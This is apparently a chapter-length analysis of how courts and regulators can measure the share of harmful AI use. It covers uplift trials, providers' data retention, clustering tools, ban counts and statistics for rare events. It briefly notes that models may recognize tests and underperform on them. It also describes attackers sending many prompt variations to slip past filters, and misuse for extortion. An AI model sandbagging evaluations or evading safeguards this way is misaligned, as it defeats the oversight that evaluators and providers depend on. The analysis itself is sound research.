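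Kapoor and colleagues defined marginal risk as the additional risk that open-weight models create compared with older technology, closed models or some other reference point. They proposed that anyone who claims a model is dangerous should name the threat and the likely attackers, establish how much of the harm already happens and what defenses already exist, show what risk the model adds, consider how easily new defenses could counter it, and state the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete, but stressed that the gaps did not make those studies wrong.

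In one of their two worked cases, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk to be low because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. In the other, fake nudes, they judged it considerable. People had long made such pictures with Photoshop, and an older Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000. But open models let people with no skill make sexual pictures of a particular person, and many of the models run on an ordinary laptop or phone. Pointing to Photoshop is therefore a weak defense for an image company.

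The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and probably no longer holds. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* reports strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud involving AI, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites research in which success rates on cyber tasks rose steadily with model capability.

Measuring marginal risk requires an experiment in which some people have the AI and others have only the older tools. Few good experiments of this kind exist. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticized earlier studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for small samples and missing control groups. Two larger experiments on biology appeared in February 2026, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

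*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. One group used only the internet, and the other used the internet plus leading AI models with some of the safety filters switched off. The tasks modeled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. However, the AI group got further on average and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

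Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

The results are compatible, because answering a hard question about a virus is a different skill from keeping cells alive in a dish. The laboratory trial is closer to the act people fear, and I expect a court would give it more weight on that point. But both experiments used models from 2025, which current models have long surpassed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compared several generations of models and still found the evidence on biology "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific". Newer models are also harder to test, because they sometimes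 recognize a test and may underperform in it.

The laboratory trial also shows how much can depend on the burden of proof. Scientists usually call a difference significant only if chance would rarely produce it, and the difference in this trial fell far short of that standard. A civil claimant has to show only that something is more likely than not. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated a 78% chance that AI raised the completion rate for the core tasks, and their best estimate was that it multiplied the rate by about 1.3. A claimant could use that to argue that AI probably helps a little. The developer would reply that the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and that the plausible range ran from 0.69 to 2.35 times. On that evidence, neither side could prove that AI makes a large difference or that it makes none.

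Some developers use marginal risk to set their own limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's threshold for weapons, which is met when an AI gives a non-expert "material uplift" beyond publicly available tools. The threshold does not depend on the share of harmful use, which is sensible for such a rare danger. But the company does not say how much uplift is material, so an outsider could not tell whether a result like 1.3 times uplift meets the threshold.

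The choice of comparison can also hide an increase in risk. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, an open model that only repeats what is already cheap and available elsewhere adds very little risk. That is true of a single release. But suppose one company's model doubles the success rate of scams, and nine competitors then release equally good models. Each of the nine could truthfully tell a court that its model added nothing to what was available the day before, although scams now succeed twice as often. A regulator can avoid this by comparing every developer's model with the same baseline, such as the tools people had before any of the ten models existed.

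## What usage data a developer can produce

A judge may order a chatbot's developer to produce its records for the year of the claimant's injury, having already decided what unit to count, which harm, and over what period. The developer may truthfully answer that it deleted most of them months ago. Which records remain depends on the type of customer, the contract, and whether an automatic filter flagged the conversation.

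### What a hosted service records

Every request to a hosted model arrives with its text, an account and a time. The service usually also gets the type of device and a rough location. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which covers its Gemini chatbot, also lists uploaded files, feedback, material from connected apps, and the steps the model took to reach its answer.

Companies keep these records for several purposes and delete them on different schedules. For customers of its API, the connection through which other firms' software sends requests to a model, OpenAI distinguishes application state from abuse monitoring logs. Application state is the data a feature needs to work, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. The company uses abuse monitoring logs to enforce its rules, and they can contain prompts, responses and the labels that classifiers gave them.

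OpenAI also has usage statistics and billing records, which contain no customer text. A firm that charges by the amount of text it processes has good reason to keep these records, so it will usually know how many requests it received even after it has deleted the requests themselves. For an old period, a developer can therefore often supply the total number of requests but have trouble showing how many were harmful or lawful.

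### How long the records last

Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat stays on the account until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then removes it from its systems within 30 days. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies much the same rule to consumers under *How long do you store my data?*. Its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets automatic deletion at 30 days for API customers. Google keeps text sent through its Gemini API for 55 days. The table gives the terms as of autumn 2026.

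| Kind of use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Temporary or incognito chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business plans, unless flagged | 72 hours |
| API | Up to 30 days for most features | 30 days | 55 days |
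| Flagged or reviewed material | Longer if needed to prevent harm | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years |
| Zero-retention customers | No text | No text | Text and identifiers cleared before logging |

All three companies make an exception for legal duties. OpenAI had to explain one to its users after a court order in its dispute with the *New York Times*.

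The long periods in the fourth row are less helpful than they look. If a claimant sued over misuse of an API product 14 months after the event, Anthropic would still have the conversations its classifiers flagged, along with their scores, but would have deleted all the ordinary traffic from the month of the event. It could divide flagged conversations by total requests, but nobody could find out how many harmful conversations the classifiers had missed, because that requires a sample of the traffic they passed as harmless.

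Google Cloud, the company's service for businesses, also lacks logs of unflagged use, in this case from the start. For most of its models, Google logs prompts for abuse monitoring only after a classifier has detected suspicious activity. It keeps these logs for up to 90 days, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from the logging by default.

The small random sample suggested earlier would fill this gap at little expense because it would include unflagged requests. OpenAI's terms already allow something close to this. For some business customers on its more private arrangements, the company may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. The terms don't state the sample's size or how OpenAI draws it, and a court would need to know both.

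Consumer chats last longer, but users can delete them, and those with something to hide have more reason to. In the earlier example, 4,000 of the image service's 1,000,000 monthly sessions, or 0.4%, involved fake nudes. Suppose that a year later the ordinary customers have deleted a tenth of their sessions and the abusers have deleted 70% of theirs. The company's servers now hold 896,400 ordinary sessions and 1,200 bad ones, so an accurate count of what remains gives a harmful share of 0.13%. The measured share has fallen by two thirds only because of the deletions. A claimant should therefore ask early for a count, and ask what proportion of the period's conversations no longer exists.

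### Customers whose text the developer does not keep

Zero data retention is a contract term under which the developer processes a business customer's requests without storing their text. OpenAI grants it to customers who apply and makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow the rules. Google removes the text, internet addresses and account identifiers but keeps a blank record marked as sanitized. These records can be counted, so a total number of requests may still exist.

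Many customers with zero-retention contracts are banks, hospitals and law firms, whose staff probably misuse the model less than anonymous consumers do, so leaving them out would raise the measured harmful share. But a company that builds a public app can also have a zero-retention contract, and then thousands of strangers may be using the model without the developer keeping any of their prompts. Criminals also use business accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports misuse that involved stolen credentials belonging to the company's enterprise customers.

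In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention by default on its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists them, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 onward, and sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for every customer on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* attributes the change to attacks that show up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and any one of them might look odd but harmless.

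OpenAI proposed instead to look for patterns without holding the text, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August. Under OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer's text stays on servers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer has. Automated systems examine related requests together and send OpenAI an alert with a category and a severity. OpenAI's staff do not see the conversation, even when the system has flagged it, except for images that may show child sexual abuse, which the company keeps for manual review because American law requires it to report them.

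Anthropic soon announced a similar arrangement, in which monitoring data can be stored in the customer's own cloud account and alerts go to the customer's staff. Until it is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention after all, so the contrast between the two firms has mostly disappeared.

Both designs protect privacy, but they make it harder to prove how a system is used. OpenAI could truthfully report, say, 300 severe fraud alerts among a million requests from banks, yet be unable to show a judge that any of the 300 was fraud. The proof would be on the banks' servers. An American claimant would have to subpoena each bank, and each has its own reasons to resist. In Europe, the disclosure duty in the new Product Liability Directive covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and a developer without the keys can argue that this excludes the text.

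### What the deployer sees

A bank with a customer-service chatbot can keep its own copy of every conversation, whatever its supplier does. Google has made this easier. Its *Data logging and sharing* describes how customers of the paid Gemini API get logs of their own calls, private to their project and separate from Google's abuse logs. For the main way of calling the model, logging is on by default in projects created on or after October 26, 2026, and customers can turn it off at any time. Google's workplace products let the employer's administrators decide whether to keep conversations for months, years or indefinitely.

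The deployer also knows who its customers are, so it can count them. The bank's 50,000 customers may all reach the developer through one account, in which case the developer's figure for the harmful share of *accounts* would count the whole bank as a single user. If the dispute is over the share of people who use the system harmfully, only the bank can supply that figure.

A developer can see usage across many apps that run on its model. A fraudster who spreads work over ten of them looks like a minor customer to each app, but the developer may be able to link the activity. The developer's data is still incomplete, because large cloud companies resell the models. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained text stays with that company, although Google's terms require customers of some Claude models to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic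 also leaves these partners to do their own screening for abusive images. An order to Anthropic for "all Claude usage" might therefore produce only part of it.

### Sorting conversations without reading them

Where the text does exist, there is too much of it for people to read, and users would object to people reading it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) describes how Anthropic uses its own models to read it instead. Several later studies of AI use rely on this method or a similar one.

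Clio starts with a sample of conversations and extracts attributes, called "facets", from each, such as the language, the number of turns, or what the user wanted. A program can count the turns, while a language model writes a one-sentence summary of the user's request that leaves out private details. Clio then converts each summary into a long list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar lists. A standard algorithm called k-means sorts the lists into groups, or clusters, around common centers. A model writes a title for each cluster, such as "Explain and analyze economic theories", and arranges thousands of clusters under broader headings.

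An analyst sees the titles and sizes of the clusters but never the conversations. Clio also drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how someone might extract private information from Clio's results, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum size and describes the check as a score from 1 to 5. Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private data in the final clusters.

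Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analyzing 100,000 conversations with this method would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, nearly all of it for the summaries. A large developer that still has the text can't plausibly claim that sorting it is too expensive, which supports the earlier assumption that proof costs the developer much less than it costs the claimant.

How far to believe the results is a harder matter. Anthropic tested the parts of the system separately and then tested the whole.

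| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the summary accurate? | 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as possibly harmful | 96% accurate (93% of random ones, 98% of flagged ones) |
| Does the model rank harmfulness as people do? | The same 200 | Rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement |
| Is each conversation in the right cluster? | 5,904 assignments | About 3% clearly out of place |
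| Does the whole system recover known topics? | 19,476 invented conversations on 20 ordinary topics | 94% correct |
| The same for troubling topics | 19,488 invented conversations on 18 topics, such as making illegal drugs | 84% correct |

Accuracy was 94%, far above the 5% that guessing would give, and stayed above 92% in every language tested. Tamkin and colleagues thought the score was lower on troubling topics partly because Claude was reluctant to write or discuss such material, and partly because categories overlapped.

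A court would most like to know what share of conversations are harmful, and neither of the last two tests measured that. Anthropic kept the ordinary and the troubling conversations in separate collections, so the 84% measures how well Clio told one troubling topic from another. It does not indicate how many harmful conversations Clio would find if they made up one in a thousand. The 0.84 means that the model and the human reviewers ranked conversations in roughly the same order, from mild to alarming. A model could do that and still score every conversation higher than people would, which would overstate the share above any given threshold.

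The privacy rules also make rare misuse harder to detect. If 40 conversations in a sample concern one unusual poison, a minimum cluster size of 50 hides them, or the algorithm merges them into a larger cluster with a title like "Answer chemistry homework questions". Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is unsuitable for finding rare but serious misuse and cannot prove that a behavior is absent.

Anthropic therefore runs a different version for its own enforcement. It turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, links results to accounts, and lets a few authorized staff see them. With this version, Anthropic found a large group of accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke a rule, but the accounts were abusing the system by coordinating. A judge who wants to know the share of harmful uses should ask for figures from the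 internal version, because the published figures deliberately leave out small clusters.

The internal runs also exposed errors in Anthropic's ordinary classifiers. These had wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons players listing their monsters' fighting strength and people who wanted help with résumés, apparently because résumés are full of personal details. They flagged 60% of requests for an "uncensored" novel with extreme sex and violence, but only 31% of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. A single overall accuracy figure for a classifier averages over differences like these.

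### Published studies of ordinary use

Anthropic has since used the method mostly to study work. Its Economic Index, which began in February 2025 with about a million Claude conversations, matches requests to occupational tasks, and software work was by far the largest category. In June 2025 the company estimated that emotional use made up 2.9% of conversations, with companionship and role-play together under 0.5%. These studies describe what people want from Claude, but they have no category for fraud or harassment.

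OpenAI's largest study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (September 2025), written by OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming, used a model to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80%. Programming made up 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%. The study had no main topic for misuse, so a request for a scam letter would presumably count as writing.

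The study's exclusions matter more for a lawsuit. It covered only consumer plans and left out people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, people who said they were under 18, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. Each exclusion makes sense in a study of ordinary behavior, but together they remove the accounts OpenAI had already caught breaking its rules and the age group at the center of several chatbot suits. A developer's lawyers should not offer such a study as evidence that harmful use is rare.

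A few releases do estimate the share of use that is harmful or worrying, such as OpenAI's figures on users in distress. In another, from January 2026, Anthropic researchers automatically sorted 1.5 million Claude conversations to find cases in which the assistant might seriously distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the type of distortion.

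That is a true prevalence estimate because it is based on a sample of all consumer conversations. But it differs from the share of harmful uses in the legal sense, because the researchers had a model rate the potential for harm from the text and could not see what users did next. For misuse by customers, such as fraud or fake nudes, the large developers mostly publish counts of the cases they have caught.

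### Bans, threat reports and child abuse images

Anthropic reported that it banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, 690,000 in the first half of 2025, and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. It also publishes the number of appeals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
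| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

Anthropic's ban totals halved and then doubled, but misuse of Claude may not have followed the same pattern. The totals combine bans for harmful requests with bans for connecting from countries where Anthropic does not offer the service, and they may include thousands of accounts opened by one spammer. Anthropic does not publish its total number of accounts, so readers cannot calculate the share it banned.

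Enforcement counts also rise when a company puts more effort into detecting abuse. If 200 of the image service's accounts make fake nudes in both January and June, a crude filter might catch 40 of them in January and a better one 160 in June. Bans would quadruple while the number of abusers stayed the same, and a claimant who presented the two figures to a jury as evidence of growing abuse would be penalizing the company for its better filter. Conversely, a careless company can cite its few bans as proof that its customers are well behaved.

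The appeals are weak evidence of accuracy for similar reasons. About 3% to 5% of banned users appealed. Spammers rarely appeal, and an innocent person may open an account with a competitor instead, so the success rate of appeals does not measure the proportion of wrongful bans.

Counts of child abuse material are the most regular of these, because American companies must report any they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, although the law does not require them to look for it. Anthropic's *CSAM Detection and Reporting* describes software that computes a short code from the appearance of each uploaded image and compares it with codes for images already known to the center. Anthropic reported 613 items in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. OpenAI's reports rose from fewer than 1,000 in the first half of 2024 to about 75,000 in the first half of 2025,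 which OpenAI attributed to more users, more ways to upload images and more staff to review them.

An eightfold or 75-fold rise in a year is very unlikely to reflect a change in how people behave. Matching also finds only known pictures that people upload to the developer's own services. It misses new pictures, which have no code on file, and written stories, which have no code at all.

European law also requires a more formal kind of report. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and follows templates that the European Commission prescribes. It concerns content moderation on the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the act, so it too gives counts of the company's actions against harmful material. Common templates should make companies easier to compare if their services are similar enough, though Anthropic notes that the format does not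 always suit a chatbot.

Both firms also publish threat reports that describe particular abusers in detail. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding tool to extort at least 17 organizations, and that November it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the same tool against about 30 targets. These reports are the best public evidence of how bad misuse can get, but they don't show how common it is, because a company writes up the cases it noticed and thought instructive.

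According to one OpenAI report, people used ChatGPT to check whether something was a scam up to three times as often as others used it to run scams. This comparison helps the defense, but it also implies at least one use for scamming for every three uses for checking, and OpenAI did not give the total number of uses.

### Open-weight models

A company that rents out its open-weight model as a hosted service has the usual records of use on that service. It has no logs for copies that people run themselves, and there it is in some ways worse off than Sony was in 1978.

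Sony's pollsters could telephone Betamax owners, but a developer has no list of the people who downloaded its model. If one adult in 500 runs such a model at home, a telephone survey of 1,000 adults would reach about two of them. Interviewing 800 users, as the studios' pollsters did with Betamax owners, would take about 400,000 calls. Polling an online forum for enthusiasts would be far cheaper but would miss users who aren't on forums.

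Researchers have also collected real chats by offering free access to people who agree to be recorded. Tamkin and colleagues compared two such public collections with Claude's traffic. Coding was popular in all three, but one collection contained many requests for image-generation prompts, and the other had many more users testing what the models could do and what they would refuse. People who know researchers are recording them may also withhold their most harmful requests.

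Downloads are easier to count than uses, and sites that host models publish download counts. But one downloaded copy may generate a hundred thousand pictures or none, and the counts leave out copies that people share directly.

The most informative public evidence is often what people have built from a model. In 2025 Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford searched two popular hosting sites for image models modified to make pictures of a particular real person. They found almost 35,000, mainly on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. About 96% depicted women. The people depicted ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. A user could make such a model with as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

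This evidence is strong for a claimant. Many of the variants had descriptions that signaled an intent to make sexual pictures without consent, so the evidence concerns purpose as well as capability. After 2025, a developer could hardly deny that people used open image models this way. But the evidence doesn't establish what share of use was harmful. The 15 million downloads average about 430 per variant, but no one knows how many pictures people made with them, how many of those were sexual, or how many innocent pictures people made with the same underlying models. Souter noticed a similar difficulty with the file counts in Grokster, which measured availability. Downloads are closer to use, but they don't measure it directly.

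A hosting site's rules can also distort the count. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, so a repeat of the Oxford search there should find far fewer of them, although anyone who already had a copy can still use it.

An open-weight developer can still produce the records of its tests before release, the terms of its license, and any complaints and reports of misuse it has received since.

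### The records available from each kind of deployment

A claimant or regulator can use the table to decide whom to ask. The table applies to requests made within about a month of the events. After that, much of the data in the second column is reduced to flagged conversations and totals.

| Deployment | What somebody can produce | Who can produce it | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Saved conversations, flags and classifier scores, bans, totals by user and by message | The developer | Chats that users have deleted; expired temporary chats; what people did after the conversation |
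| Developer interface (API) | Recent requests and responses, flagged material for longer, billing totals | The developer; the customer too, if it keeps logs | Who the end users were, unless the customer has recorded it; older unflagged traffic |
| Business contract with zero retention | Totals and, under the newer arrangements, the category and severity of alerts | The developer for the numbers; the customer for any text | The text, if the customer keeps none either; whether an alert was correct, unless the customer cooperates |
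| Third-party product built on the model | Conversations, customer accounts, complaints and refunds | The company that runs the product; the developer or a cloud company for recent requests | The same person's use of other products; anything the operator chose not to log |
| Open weights | Surveys, download counts, modified versions, test results | Anyone, including the claimant | Nearly all actual use |

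## Estimating a rare share from a sample

A hosted service ordered to produce usage figures may still have a month of conversations, but nobody can read a billion of them. People can read a sample and estimate the harmful share from it, or a classifier can label every conversation and an expert can correct for its errors. Both methods are fairly reliable when the harmful share is large, as it was for LimeWire, but they need much more care when it is one in a thousand or lower.

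### The margin of error

Waterman classified 1,774 LimeWire files from a list of almost seven million and put the infringing share at 92.7%, plus or minus 1.2 percentage points. That margin comes from a short formula:

margin of error = 2 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ sample size)

For LimeWire, 0.927 × 0.073 ÷ 1,774 is 0.0000381. The square root is 0.0062, and doubling it gives 0.0124, or 1.2 percentage points. Statisticians call the square root the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to random sampling. "Margin of error" generally means twice the standard error, according to Kaye and Stern (2025) in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of a manual for American judges. The range from one margin of error below the sample share to one above it is a 95% confidence interval. If an expert drew many random samples and computed a range from each, about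 95% of the ranges would contain the true share. Courts often take this to mean that the one range before them has a 95% chance of containing the true share, which Kaye and Stern say is a mistake.

The formula does not include the size of the population. The same 1,774 files would have given almost the same precision if the list had held seven billion, so a sample of 10,000 conversations is not too small just because it comes from a billion. The sample does have to be random, and making it bigger does not remove bias. In the earlier example, abusers of the image service deleted most of their sessions, so reading every surviving session would have given 0.13% with no sampling error, when the true figure was 0.4%.

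The formula is unreliable for rare events. Suppose 0.3% of the image service's pictures are fake nudes, and an expert looks at 1,000 pictures and finds three. The formula gives a margin of 0.35 percentage points, so the range runs from slightly below zero, which is impossible for a share, to 0.65%. An exact calculation, which uses the probability of each possible count, gives a range of 0.06% to 0.87%.

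Precision depends mainly on how many harmful items turn up, as exact intervals for a sample of 10,000 conversations show.

| Harmful conversations found | Estimated share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0003% to 0.056% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.81% to 1.2% |

An expert needs roughly 400 harmful cases to estimate the harmful share to within about a tenth of its true value. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, that means reading about 400,000 conversations.

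These calculations assume that the expert draws conversations one at a time. Developers may find it easier to draw accounts and read everything in them, and the number of accounts then matters more than the number of conversations. The image service had 100,000 accounts, of which 200 sent 300 requests each for fake nudes. A sample of 1,000 accounts would contain about 50,000 requests but, on average, only two abusers. About 13% of such samples would contain no abusers and give an estimate of zero. A sample with four abusers would give an estimate of 2.4%, twice the true share of 1.2%.

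### A sample with no harmful cases

If an expert reads 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds nothing harmful, the usual margin-of-error formula gives a margin of zero, which cannot be right. Kaye and Stern discuss a test in which firearms examiners compared 45 pairs of cartridges from different guns and made no errors. An examiner who is wrong 6.5% of the time would still get all 45 right in about one test out of twenty, because 0.935^45 is 0.049. The perfect score therefore cannot rule out an error rate of 6.5%.

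If the true share is p, the chance of finding no cases in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the 45 cartridge pairs, the rule gives 6.7%, close to the exact answer.

| Conversations read, none harmful | Highest share still plausible | In a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
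| 10,000 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,333 | 300,000 |
| 20 million | 0.000015%, or 1 in 6.7 million | 150 |

The sample of ChatGPT logs in the *New York Times*'s dispute with OpenAI contains 20 million conversations. Even a sample that large could easily miss the rarest dangerous conversations. In the earlier example, ten of a chatbot's billion monthly conversations were about attacking a water supply. A random sample of 20 million would include none of those ten about 82% of the time.

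The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. A claimant who tells a jury that there may be "up to 300,000" harmful conversations is technically correct, but the same sample is also consistent with none. To show at the 95% level that the share is below 0.01%, a developer needs a sample of 30,000 conversations with no harmful ones, so 10,000 is not enough.

A sample with no failures also cannot show whether a model has improved. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) considers a model before and after extra training in writing secure code, where two thousand outputs from each version typically contain no failures. It proposes measuring the failure under conditions that make it common, then using those measurements to estimate the rate under conditions where it is rare. This may suit claims about how a model behaves, because a laboratory can provoke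 the behavior, but it offers little help in estimating how often customers ask for scam letters.

### What a classifier's mistakes do

A classifier can label every conversation, which removes sampling error but introduces labeling errors. Sensitivity is the fraction of harmful conversations it catches, and specificity is the fraction of harmless ones it correctly passes. In a million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5% would flag 900 harmful conversations and 4,995 harmless ones.

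| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,895 | 994,105 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 5,895 conversations, nearly six times the true number of harmful ones. Dividing the 900 correct flags by all 5,895 shows that only 15% of the flags are right. Epidemiologists call this fraction the positive predictive value, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula:

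share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The false flags outnumber the true ones because there are 999 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the harmless ones produces many false flags.

OpenAI made the same point about its figures on users in distress, comparing its system to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It accepted some false flags to catch enough real cases. The company estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, without giving error rates. A classifier with a specificity of 99.99% would flag about 0.01% of messages even if none showed such signs. The estimate may still be right, since OpenAI may have checked the flags by hand, but a reader cannot tell without the error rates. OpenAI did warn that small differences in measurement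 can change the figures a good deal.

The image-sharing site Pinterest has used language models for over a year to estimate daily what share of the posts people view break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculated that when 0.1% of views are violations, a labeler that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless views nearly doubles the measured share. Pinterest therefore tunes its instructions to the model mainly to avoid false flags, and doesn't trust a sudden rise in the measured share until someone has checked it.

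### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the error rates are known, an expert can work backwards from the number of flags. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. The flagged share is made up of harmful items caught and harmless items flagged by mistake:

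flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Rearranging for p, the true share, gives

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the numerator is 0.005895 + 0.995 − 1 = 0.000895 and the denominator is 0.9 + 0.995 − 1 = 0.895, so the estimated share is 0.001, or 0.1%. The numerator removes the flags that mistakes alone would produce, and dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder for the cases the classifier missed.

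That works only because the example assumed the classifier's error rates were known exactly. The next table uses the same 5,895 flags but changes the assumed specificity by a tenth of a percentage point.

| Assumed specificity | Flags expected if all million were harmless | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 99.4% | 6,000 | −0.01% |
| 99.5% | 5,000 | 0.10% |
| 99.6% | 4,000 | 0.21% |

At 99.4% specificity, the classifier should have flagged 6,000 harmless conversations even if no harmful ones existed. It flagged fewer, so the estimated harmful share is negative. Edwards and colleagues explain that a negative estimate means the error rates are inconsistent with the observed flags. An error in sensitivity matters far less here, since lowering sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

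Measuring specificity accurately enough takes a very large sample. An expert would have to check about 20,000 harmless conversations to know it to within a tenth of a percentage point, and the answer could still fall anywhere between the first and last rows of the table. Estimating the final share to within a tenth of its value would take about 2.5 million harmless conversations. Reading 400,000 random conversations and counting the harmful ones, without a classifier, would give the same precision.

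Published validation samples are often much smaller. In the worked example by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The test's specificity came from a separate study with only 32 uninfected women, one of whom tested positive. Correcting for test errors reduced the estimated share with HIV to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data could not rule out zero. If that one uninfected woman had tested negative, the corrected figure would have been about 5.7%.

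Language models used as labelers have the same problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points made by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 human-labeled pairs, the model identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and correctly labeled 91 of the other 94 as not similar (96.8%). The study applied the Rogan-Gladen formula and set the estimate to zero whenever the model flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs. This convention is reasonable for a common event, but a developer that used it for a rare harm could report a share of 0% when it had learned only that the harm was too rare for its classifier to measure. With these error rates, fewer than 3% of the flags in the million-conversation example would be correct.

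### Reading from both piles

The remedy is to use the classifier only to sort conversations into flagged and unflagged groups, and have people label a random sample from each. The estimate is based on their labels, so it does not depend on an assumed value for the classifier's specificity.

Suppose reviewers read 600 of the 5,895 flagged conversations and find 92 harmful, or 15.3%. At that rate, the full set would contain about 900 harmful conversations, with a range of roughly 730 to 1,080. Reading all 5,895 would remove this uncertainty.

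The number of harmful conversations the classifier missed is harder to estimate. Reviewers read 10,000 of the 994,105 unflagged conversations and find one that is harmful. Each conversation they read represents about 99, so the best estimate is about 99 missed cases. The 95% interval runs from about 3 to about 550. If the classifier had missed 550, a sample of 10,000 would include at most one of them only about 2.5% of the time. If it had missed three, the sample would include at least one of them about 3% of the time.

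Even if reviewers read every flagged conversation, the total number of harmful conversations could be anywhere from about 900 to 1,450. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from harmful conversations the classifier missed, since its sensitivity could be anything from 62% to over 99%. The range is still narrower than the one of about 575 to 1,635 that would come from reading the same number of conversations, 15,895, chosen at random. Reading 100,000 unflagged conversations and finding ten harmful ones would narrow the estimated number of misses to between about 50 and 180.

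Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, did this with 124,757 discussions from GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code. A small language model labeled each discussion toxic or not, and a second program picked out 1,874 that the model had probably mislabeled. Two of the researchers read these in about 16 hours and changed 169 labels, 155 of them from non-toxic to toxic. Their corrections raised the count of toxic discussions from 805 to 946.

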